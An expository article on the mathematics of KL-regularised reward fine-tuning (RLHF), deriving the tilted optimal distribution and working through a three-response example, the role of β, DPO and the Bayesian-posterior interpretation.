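# The response distribution produced by KL-regularised reward fine-tuning

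## From pairwise comparisons to a tuned response distribution

KL-regularised reward fine-tuning adjusts a language model to human judgements. People compare the model's responses, and a developer fits a numerical reward to their choices. Further training then moves the model toward responses with high reward, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Practitioners call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

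In the ideal outcome of this training, the probability of each response to a prompt is exactly its probability before training multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Researchers agree on this formula but disagree about what the resulting probabilities represent.

### Models as distributions over responses

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a language model, and a response is the complete text that the model returns. The model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) define a language model this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For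 a fixed prompt, a model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses. The notation π(y) stands for the probability of response y, with the prompt left implicit. Papers on reinforcement learning call π a policy.

The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained chose each token from 50,257 options, so a continuation of only 24 tokens could take more than 10^112 forms. An invented case with three responses is enough to show how the method works. Suppose a prompt asks how to remove a wine stain from a shirt. Response A is a line of general advice, response B names a remedy, and response C gives the steps in order. Before reward fine-tuning, the model gives A probability 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1.

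This starting point is the reference model, ref(y), which has usually been trained on a large body of text and then on demonstrations of good answers. Imitating text does not always produce good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Training therefore needs something other than frequency in the text to separate good responses from common ones, and RLHF uses human choices between responses.

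### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble giving responses consistent, fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Annotators now typically see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one.

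Annotators do not all choose alike. When the researchers on that project made the four-way choices themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would have given 25%. A model of the data therefore has to predict how often one response beats another, and the usual choice for this is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a reward r(y), a single number, and that

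P(y beats y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')))

Each response y has a weight, exp(r(y)). If one response has twice the weight of another, it wins two comparisons out of three. (Psychologists use the same expression, called the Luce choice rule, as a theory of how people choose.) Only ratios of weights affect the prediction, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

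In the example, let the weights of A, B and C be 1, 2 and 4. The rewards are their natural logarithms (0, 0.69 and 1.39). B then beats A in 2/3 of comparisons, C beats B in 2/3, and C beats A in 4/5. The last figure follows from the first two because odds multiply along a chain under the Bradley-Terry model, so odds of two to one for B over A and two to one for C over B give odds of four to one for C over A. Real annotators' choices may not fit this model, but the example assumes that they do, so any oddity in the result must have another cause.

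Nobody observes the rewards directly. Developers estimate them with a neural network, commonly a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts this network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each recorded comparison the loss is

−log P(winner beats loser)

and the training minimises its average over the data. A confident wrong prediction costs a great deal, and a confident right one almost nothing. If B beats A in a fraction p of comparisons and the network predicts a fraction q, the average loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the predicted rates for A, B and C therefore settle at 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, and the fitted rewards match 0, 0.69 and 1.39 up to a shared constant. The result is the learned reward.

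### The objective

A developer who simply maximised the average reward would end up with a model that always gives response C, since any probability left on A or B lowers the average. RLHF adds a cost for departing from the reference model. The cost uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π || ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ref(y) )

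The sum runs over all responses. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: the average uses the tuned model's probabilities, so responses that the tuned model favours far more than the reference model did account for most of the cost. A model that always answers with C pays log(1/0.1), or 2.30. The full objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π || ref)

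where E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π and β is a positive number that sets the price of divergence. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Notation varies, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the price as 1/β, so that a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. First, it rewards variety in the model's output. Second, it keeps the model producing the kinds of text on which the learned reward is accurate, since the reward network was trained on comparisons of the reference model's responses and may be badly wrong on other text. Third, in their experiments on writing style, the penalty was part of the task, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep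 it coherent and on topic. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers do not always include the penalty explicitly, but add that a model rarely trains for long enough to move far from where it began.

### Deriving the best distribution

The distribution that maximises J follows from rearranging the objective. Written out as sums, it is

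J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ref(y) )

Both terms are averages over π, so they fit under a single sum. The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), and putting this inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The sum now resembles a KL divergence, with the expression in square brackets in the place of the second distribution. That expression is never negative, but its values over all responses do not generally add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z, repairs this:

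Z = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The bracket is then Z times π*(y). Because the probabilities π(y) sum to one, the factor Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so J is at most β log Z, and it reaches that value when π equals π*. Nicolicioiu and colleagues call π* a tilted distribution because the reward raises the reference probabilities of some responses and lowers those of others.

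The same line proves that the optimum is unique. Any π falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π || π*), which is positive unless π and π* are identical. This property of KL divergence, known as Gibbs' inequality, follows from the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π shows that −KL(π || π*) is at most 1 − 1 = 0, with equality only if the two distributions give every response the same probability.

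Rafailov and colleagues carry out this derivation in an appendix. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the only fact about optimisation it requires is that KL divergence is non-negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. There is no need to differentiate or to check that a stationary point is a maximum. The only condition is that Z be finite, which is guaranteed if the set of responses is finite, as it is when there is a maximum length, or if the reward has an upper limit.

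The argument uses two different KL divergences. The penalty in the original objective is the divergence from the tuned model to the reference model, and it is usually positive at the optimum. The rewritten objective contains the divergence from the tuned model to π*, which is zero at the optimum.

Training maximises the average of J over many prompts. Each prompt x contributes a term β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*), in which π and π* are the distributions for that prompt alone. If the model can represent any distribution for each prompt independently, every divergence can be zero at the same time. Solving the prompts one by one then also solves the average, and how often each prompt occurs in training makes no difference. Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption when they allow any distribution as a candidate. An actual network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that improves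 its answers about stains may worsen its answers about tax. If the network cannot match every π*, the more frequent prompts have more influence on the result.

The formula is hard to use because Z is a sum over every possible response, and no computer can add up 10^112 terms. Developers therefore approximate π* by training on sampled responses.

### Earlier uses of the formula

The formula is much older than language models. In statistical physics, the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution gives each state of a system a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature); reward corresponds to negative energy and β to temperature. The same form entered control theory in the mid-2000s. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, showed that when the cost of steering a noisy system is quadratic, the lowest achievable cost is a free energy, a logarithm of a sum over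 paths like log Z, with the noise level acting as temperature. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, made the cost of control a KL divergence between the system's transition probabilities with and without control. His optimal transition probabilities are the uncontrolled ones multiplied by an exponential that is larger for next states with lower future cost, then normalised. Theodorou and Todorov connected the two approaches in 2012, according to the history in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025). Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained one network on existing melodies or molecules, then rewarded a second for following music theory or for drug-like properties while penalising its divergence from the first. Ziegler and colleagues took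 the penalty from that work, combined it with a reward fitted to human choices, and stated the optimal policy in the form above. Jaques and colleagues cite Todorov and Kappen, and Ziegler and colleagues cite Jaques, so Dymetman's statement that research on language models largely rediscovered these results independently is too strong for this line of work.

### The result for three responses

We set β = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, though values used in practice are often smaller. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used 0.1 and 0.03 for their two summarisation tasks. With β = 1, we get the tilted distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the weight exp(r) and dividing by the sum of these products, Z = 1.6.

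| Response | Reference probability | exp(r) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The maximum of the objective J is log 1.6, or 0.47. The unchanged reference model has an average reward of 0.35 and no penalty, so its J is 0.35. A model that always gives C has a reward of 1.39 and a penalty of 2.30, so its J is −0.92, far below the reference model's.

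Fine-tuning raised C's probability from 0.1 to 0.25 and lowered A's from 0.6 to 0.375. A is still 1.5 times as likely as C, although annotators who compare the two choose C 80% of the time. This mismatch occurs even though the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the reward fits their choices without error, and the distribution is the exact optimum of the objective.

At the optimum, A, B and C all have the same reward after subtracting their own share of the penalty: r(y) − β log(π(y)/ref(y)) = 0.47. A has a reward of 0, and the penalty term adds 0.47 because the tuned model produces A less often than the reference model did. C has a reward of 1.39, and the penalty term subtracts 0.92 because the tuned model produces C two and a half times as often. Moving a little more probability from A to C would therefore not improve the objective. The reference odds were six to one in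 favour of A over C, and C is preferred to A by four to one in the comparisons, so the tuned odds are 6/4, or three to two in favour of A.

This arithmetic explains the numbers but not whether three to two is a sensible result. Four interpretations of the distribution bear on that question. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, A stays ahead because a strong prior outweighs somewhat weaker evidence. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, argue that the learned reward already describes a distribution over responses implicit in the annotators' choices, here 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which a model could in principle sample from directly. *Expected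 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward in itself drives a model toward a few responses, and on this account A and B survive only because the KL penalty counteracts this. Halpern and colleagues interpret the learned reward as the outcome of a vote that ranks each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, so fine-tuning shifts probability toward the highest-ranked responses.

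## What the formula says about the probabilities of responses

The formula's consequences hold under all four interpretations of what the tuned probabilities mean. Most take only a line or two of algebra to derive, and the wine-stain example gives a number for each.

### Odds between two responses

Dividing one tilted probability by another cancels Z, which is the same for both:

π*(y) / π*(y') = [ref(y) / ref(y')] × exp((r(y) − r(y'))/β)

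Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that y beats y' in a comparison are exp(r(y) − r(y')). The exponential factor is therefore the comparison odds raised to the power 1/β:

tuned odds = reference odds × (Bradley-Terry odds)^(1/β)

At β = 1, this gives the odds of three to two in favour of A over C found earlier. Setting β to 0.5 squares C's comparison odds against A, from four to one to sixteen to one, and C becomes 2.7 times as likely as A. Setting β to 2 instead takes the square root of the four-to-one odds, giving two to one, and A becomes three times as likely as C. The two responses are equally likely when 4^(1/β) equals 6, the reference odds of A over C, so β is about 0.77. A developer who wants the tuned model to prefer C to A, as annotators do, needs a β below that value.

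The identity involves only the two responses being compared. Removing B, or adding a hundred other responses, changes Z and therefore every probability, but A remains 1.5 times as likely as C at β = 1. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds at every β. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this property one token at a time, giving a reward of 1 to the token that appears in a demonstration and 0 to every other token. The tilt multiplies the odds of the demonstrated token against any other by exp(1/β) and leaves the odds among the other tokens unchanged.

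### The zero point and scale of the reward

Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the tuned probabilities. Each factor exp(r(y)/β) is multiplied by exp(c/β), and so is Z, so the change cancels. In the example, adding 5 to all three rewards at β = 1 raises Z from 1.6 to 237, but the tuned probabilities are still 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a constant, and Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that equivalent rewards also rank the same response first. Annotators compared only responses to the same prompt, so a reward of 3 for an answer about stains and 1 for an answer about tax is no evidence that the first answer is better.

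Multiplying every reward by the same factor changes the response distribution unless β is multiplied by that factor too. The formula contains the reward only as r(y)/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Knowing that β = 0.1 therefore gives little idea of how far a model will move unless we also know how widely the rewards are spread. When a developer fits the reward with the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons determine that spread, because doubling the rewards would raise the predicted share of comparisons in which C beats A from 80% to 94%. If the developer then rescales the fitted rewards before fine-tuning, the effect is the same as choosing a different β.

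### Responses that the reference model almost never gives

If ref(y) is zero, fine-tuning cannot introduce the response y, because ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is zero however large the reward. The objective also rules it out, since the KL penalty is infinite for any model that gives y positive probability.

Language models usually compute token probabilities by a function that never returns exactly zero, so in practice the question is how far a rare response can rise. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference model and must lie between the smallest and largest values of that factor. No response can therefore become more likely by a factor greater than

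exp((highest reward − lowest reward)/β)

and none can become less likely by more than the same factor. Kang states this bound for rewards between −B and B, where it is exp(2B/β). In the example at β = 1 the bound is 4. The actual factors are 0.625 for A, 1.25 for B and 2.5 for C.

Suppose a fourth response, D, has a reference probability of one in a million and beats A in 1,000 comparisons out of 1,001. At β = 1 its product is 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001, and the tuned model gives it about once in 1,600 responses. At β = 0.5 the comparison odds are squared, so the product becomes 1 and D appears 23% of the time. Whether the reference model effectively rules out a response therefore depends on β as well as on the reference probability.

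### From large β to small

As β grows, r(y)/β approaches zero for every response, each exponential approaches 1, and the tilted distribution approaches the reference model. As β shrinks toward zero, the odds in favour of the response with the highest reward grow without limit. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes this limit as plain reward maximisation among the responses that the reference model can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. If B's reward had equalled C's, the limit would be 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C.

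The table gives the tilted distribution for four values of β, with its mean reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.347 | 0.163 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 1.38 | 2.28 |

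With the same reference model and the same comparisons, the most likely response depends on β. It is A when β is above 1, B when β is between 0.63 and 1, and C when β is below 0.63. At β = 0.1, C has almost all of the probability.

Each row also gives the highest mean reward possible without a larger KL divergence from the reference model. If a distribution's KL divergence is no greater than that of π*, its penalty is no higher than that of π*, and neither is its value of J. Its mean reward is J plus the penalty, so it cannot be higher either. In this example, no model with a KL divergence of 0.14 or less can have a mean reward above 0.61. Dymetman also proves that, of all distributions with a given mean reward, the tilted one is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) stress that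 this limit applies to every training method, including those that never use J, although the models they trained mostly fell well short of it.

### How fast the reward rises

It is easier to follow the rise in mean reward by using t = 1/β, which increases as the penalty weakens. The logarithm of the tilted probability is

log π*(y) = log ref(y) + t r(y) − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to t is Σ ref(y) r(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z, which is simply the mean reward under π*. The logarithm of each probability therefore changes at the rate

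r(y) − E[r]

A response gains probability while its reward is above the current mean and loses probability once the mean exceeds its reward. This is why B's probability rises and then falls in the table. B's reward is 0.69, and the mean reaches that value at β = 0.77, where B's probability peaks at 0.38.

Since each probability changes at the rate π*(y)(r(y) − E[r]), the mean reward changes at the rate

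Σ π*(y) r(y) (r(y) − E[r]) = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r)

The variance here is that of the reward under the tilted distribution. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives the same identity from the second derivative of log Z. A variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the mean of the learned reward. At β = 1 the variance in the example is 0.293. Raising t from 1 to 1.1 should therefore add about 0.029 to the mean, and direct calculation gives 0.0294. At β = 0.1 the variance is 0.0014 because nearly every response is already C, so there is little reward left to gain.

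The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of log(π*(y)/ref(y)), or t E[r] − log Z, where t = 1/β. Its derivative with respect to t is E[r] + t Var(r) − E[r] = t Var(r), so the KL divergence also rises as β falls. Expected reward has derivative Var(r), and dividing this by t Var(r) gives β. At the optimum, a small increase in KL divergence therefore raises expected reward by β times that increase, which is 20 times as much at β = 2 as at β = 0.1.

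Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression for the whole gain over the reference model:

gain in mean reward = β [KL(π* || ref) + KL(ref || π*)]

The proof uses the identity log(π*(y)/ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z. The average of this quantity under π* is the first divergence, and its average under the reference model is minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z, so the sum of the divergences equals the difference in mean reward divided by β. In the example at β = 1, the divergences are 0.137 and 0.123, and their sum is the gain in mean reward, 0.26.

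If the rewards of responses drawn from the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain has a simpler form. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) gives another normal density, with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/β. The gain is therefore σ²/β. The average of exp(r/β) under a normal distribution is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and substituting this for Z gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β leaves

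gain in mean reward = σ √(2 KL)

Doubling the gain then takes four times the divergence. Researchers had seen this square-root pattern in experiments before anyone explained it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that no tuned model can gain more than σ√(2 KL) in expected reward if the rewards under the reference model are sub-Gaussian, meaning that a normal distribution with parameter σ bounds how heavy their tails are. With somewhat heavier tails, the bound has an additional term proportional to the KL divergence, so reward can grow faster.

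With only three responses, the reward in the example can't follow a normal distribution, so the formula is slightly off. The standard deviation of the reward under the reference model is 0.465, which gives a predicted gain of 0.243 at β = 1, compared with the true 0.26. This is consistent with Mroueh's bound because the σ in the bound can be larger than the standard deviation. For rewards confined to an interval, half the width of the interval is always a large enough σ. Here that is 0.69, so the bound on the gain is 0.36.

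### Tuning in several rounds

Developers often tune a model more than once, with the result of one round as the reference model for the next. Suppose the first round uses reward r₁ and weight β₁, and the second uses r₂ and β₂. The second tilt multiplies the probabilities that the first one produced, so the final distribution is proportional to

ref(y) exp( r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ )

The scaled rewards from the two rounds add, and the order of the rounds makes no difference. If both rounds use the same reward, their values of 1/β add, so two rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities after the first round (0.375, 0.375 and 0.25) by 1, 2 and 4 and normalising gives 0.176, 0.353 and 0.471, as in the table. Ten rounds at β = 1 would produce the row for β = 0.1.

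Resetting the reference model therefore weakens the penalty, even if β stays the same. Each of the two rounds ends at a KL divergence of only about 0.14 from its starting model, or 0.28 in total, but the final model's divergence from the original is 0.57. Dymetman proves that this divergence equals the sum of the two rounds' divergences plus the second round's gain in mean reward divided by β₁. That last term is 0.29 here, which accounts for the difference.

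Zhao and colleagues use the addition rule to analyse a common two-stage procedure, in which a model learns from demonstrations and then trains on rewards. In ordinary training on demonstrations, the target distribution gives the demonstrated token all the probability. In their framework, this target is the limit of a tilt as β approaches zero, and it leaves the second stage nothing to reweight. They instead used a tilt with a positive β as the first stage's target. After both stages, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.55% on six mathematics and programming tests, 4.49 points more than with ordinary training on demonstrations. The addition rule applies only loosely to that experiment, because the rewards were for single tokens in the first stage and complete answers in the second.

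An error in the learned reward also behaves like an extra round. If the reward network returns the correct reward plus an error e(y), the result is the correct tilted distribution multiplied by exp(e(y)/β) and normalised again. A reward for A that is 0.2 too high multiplies A's odds against the other responses by 1.22 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.1. The effect is larger at small β because the model then follows the reward more closely, including its errors. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), a work on robot control that uses the same formula, proves that if no reward is wrong by more than ε, then no probability is wrong by more than a factor of exp(2ε/β).

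### Probabilities of sets of responses

People seldom care about the probability of one exact string of text. They want to know how often a model names a remedy, refuses a request or makes a false claim, and many different responses count as doing each of these. The probability of a set S is the sum over its members:

π*(S) = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, for y in S

Let S contain the two responses that give specific help, B and C. Their products at β = 1 are 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing their sum by 1.6 gives S a probability of 0.625. The fine-tuned model therefore gives specific help 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% for the reference model.

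Dividing a response into several wordings with the same reward doesn't change their total probability. If A stands for a thousand wordings of the same general advice, each with reference probability 0.0006 and a reward of 0, the wordings together still have a tuned probability of 0.375. Any single wording is then far less likely than C, but a user would still receive general advice more often than the steps in order.

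The gain of a set depends on the average of exp(r(y)/β) over its members, which can be high even when their average reward is low. As β shrinks, the set's highest-reward member comes to affect this average more than a typical member does. For example, A and C together have an average reward of 0.20 under the reference model, compared with 0.69 for B. Their combined probability falls from 0.7 in the reference model to 0.625 at β = 1, but it reaches 0.997 at β = 0.1, almost all of it from C.

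*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends the calculation to any numerical feature g(y) of a response, such as its length:

change in the mean of g = Cov( g(y), exp(r(y)/β) ) / Z

The covariance between g(y) and exp(r(y)/β) is taken under the reference model. The tuned mean of g(y) is the reference average of g(y) exp(r(y)/β) divided by Z, and subtracting the reference average of g(y) gives the covariance divided by Z. If g is 1 for responses in a set and 0 for all others, its mean is the probability of the set. For the set of B and C, the covariance is 1.0 − 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.36. Dividing by Z = 1.6 gives 0.225, so the set's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.625.

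A developer can use the formula to predict the ideal result of fine-tuning without doing any, by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them and weighting each by exp(r(y)/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a model that summarises posts and for one that should refuse harmful requests, with the reward itself as the feature. Their estimates typically settled within a thousand samples per prompt. Small values of β needed more samples, because a few responses with high rewards carry most of the weight. In the example at β = 0.1, C accounts for 99.7% of the total weight but only one sample in ten.

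### Recovering the reward from the tuned model

The formula gives the tuned probabilities in terms of the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / ref(y) ) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the comparisons between those responses or the optimum. In the example at β = 1, it equals 0.47, the value that A, B and C all had after the penalty.

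Rafailov and colleagues built Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on this inversion. Their method has no separate reward network. It treats β log(π(y)/ref(y)) as the reward implied by the model in training, and puts that reward into the usual loss for comparisons:

−log σ( β log( π(winner)/ref(winner) ) − β log( π(loser)/ref(loser) ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which turns a difference in reward into a Bradley-Terry probability. Z cancels in the subtraction, which avoids computing the sum over all possible responses.

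Training starts with π equal to the reference model, so all implied rewards are zero and each response in a comparison has a predicted 50% chance of winning. Each recorded comparison raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to the probability the model currently assigns to the opposite result. As with a separate reward network, the loss is lowest when the predicted rates match the rates at which annotators prefer each response. The ratios π(y)/ref(y) are then proportional to exp(r(y)/β), and the model is π*.

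Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution can represent every Bradley-Terry reward, up to the irrelevant constant. According to Kang, the equivalence with reward fine-tuning requires both methods to find the exact minimum of the comparison loss over matching sets of rewards and models. If training is only approximate, their results can differ.

The inversion also shows how much the tuned probabilities reveal about people's choices. Given π*, the reference model and β, the comparison rates follow exactly:

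P(y beats y') = a(y)^β / ( a(y)^β + a(y')^β ), where a(y) = π*(y)/ref(y)

For C and A at β = 1, the ratios are 2.5 and 0.625, so C wins 2.5/(2.5 + 0.625) = 80% of comparisons. Someone who had both models but did not know β could still tell that annotators prefer C to A, since C's ratio is higher, but not by how large a majority. With the same two models, C would win 67% of comparisons if β were 0.5, and 94% if it were 2.

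We cannot tell from the tuned model alone even which of two responses annotators prefer. Probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 at β = 1 could come from the reference model in the example, with C beating A 80% of the time. They could also come from a reference model that already had those probabilities and annotators who chose at random. If the reference model had instead given each response a probability of one third, the same tuned probabilities would mean that C wins only 40% of its comparisons with A. Any set of Bradley-Terry comparison rates is compatible with these tuned probabilities, because a reference model proportional to π*(y) exp(−r(y)/β) would always produce them.

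## The view that the tuned model is a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence. The revised, or posterior, probability is proportional to the prior probability multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The tilted distribution has the same form, with ref(y) in place of the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is Bayesian inference and that the KL penalty follows from this.

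### Fine-tuning as variational inference

The derivation starts from an event O, called optimality, which occurs with probability exp(r(y)) when the response is y. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the derivation requires every reward to be zero or less. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, O is the event that the text is inoffensive.

The rewards in the wine-stain example meet this condition once we subtract 1.39 from each, which leaves the tuned probabilities unchanged. O then has probability 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C. A response drawn from the reference model satisfies O with probability 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probabilities are 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 for A, 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 for B and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for C, the same as in the tilted distribution at β = 1.

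With a real language model nobody can add up the terms for every response. Statisticians who face a posterior of this kind often use variational inference, which means choosing a distribution π that they can handle and adjusting it until it is as close to the posterior as possible. At β = 1, the steps are

log P(O) = log Σ π(y) [ref(y) exp(r(y)) / π(y)]

≥ Σ π(y) log [ref(y) exp(r(y)) / π(y)]

= E[r(y)] − KL(π || ref)

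The first line multiplies and divides each term by π(y). The second uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The third is the RLHF objective J. Statisticians call this an evidence lower bound, and it is less than log P(O) by KL(π || π*). In the example, log P(O) = log 0.4 ≈ −0.92. With the shifted rewards, the untuned reference model has a J of −1.04, so training can raise J by at most 0.12.

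The KL penalty follows from this derivation because the posterior contains ref(y) as its prior. A different prior would produce a different penalty, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) notes that a uniform prior would turn it into a bonus for randomness. A developer who starts from reward maximisation has to justify the penalty separately, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving the variety of the original model's text, a claim that other researchers dispute.

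### Choosing a target and approximating it

On the Bayesian view, fine-tuning has two tasks. The developer first decides what distribution the model should have, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, and then finds a way to sample from it, which they call inference. Multiplying the reference distribution by an exponential of reward is only one choice of target. If a chatbot must never swear, the target could be the reference distribution with every response containing a swear word removed and the rest rescaled, so that the permitted responses keep their relative probabilities.

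A program can sometimes sample from a target without any training. For the three responses about the stain, it could draw from the reference model, keep A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C every time, and draw again whenever it discards a response. Its output would follow the tilted distribution exactly, and it would need 2.5 draws per response on average. Korbak and colleagues treat filters of this kind and fine-tuning as two approaches to the same inference problem. Separating the target from the method of sampling it also helps with diagnosis. If a tuned model gives general advice too often, either the developer chose a poor target or the training failed to reach a good one, and these faults need different remedies.

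Training can minimise the KL divergence between the tuned model π and the target π* in either direction. Maximising J minimises KL(π || π*), an average over the tuned model's own responses. The reverse, KL(π* || π), is an average over the target's responses. *GIST* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, uses the reverse divergence to fit the tilted distribution to responses collected in advance. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target, but a model that cannot match it may approximate it differently under each.

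Korbak and colleagues use the reversed divergence to argue that reward maximisation is not what makes RLHF work. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward without a KL penalty made text repetitive and less fluent. They also cite generative distributional control, which minimises the reversed divergence without reinforcement learning and gave results comparable with those of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that successful fine-tuning requires divergence minimisation but not reinforcement learning. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) provides newer evidence that reinforcement learning is not required. In experiments on Qwen3 models, ordinary supervised training on responses weighted by reward performed about as well as standard methods.

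These comparisons show that a developer can do without reinforcement learning, but not that reward maximisation plays no part in RLHF's success. Maximising J and minimising KL(π || π*) are the same operation, so no experiment on that objective can favour one description over the other. The evidence that training fails without the penalty is also less clear than it looks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses experiments by Gao and co-workers that compared an explicit KL penalty with stopping training early. At the same divergence from the reference model, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the true reward it was a proxy for. Hubinger and colleagues regard early stopping as an implicit penalty, so the result is compatible with closeness to the reference model mattering. But they do not think the exact formula for the posterior holds when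 the penalty is only implicit.

### Conditioning on a win

To be a likelihood in the ordinary sense, exp(r/β) has to be the probability of some event. Since the data are comparisons, an obvious candidate is the event that a response beats some fixed alternative, such as A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B beats A with probability 2/3 and C beats A with probability 4/5, and we can count A against itself as 1/2. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these win probabilities gives 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.08 for C, which sum to 0.58.

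| Response | Reference probability | Probability of beating A | Conditioned on beating A | Tilted, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.517 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.345 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.138 | 0.250 |

Literal conditioning changes the model much less than the tilt does. A win probability cannot exceed 1, and A's is already 1/2, so conditioning can at most double a response's odds against A, while the exponential tilt has no such limit. At β = 1, the tilted model gives the rare response D from earlier about once in 1,600 responses, while a model conditioned on beating A would give it about once in 580,000.

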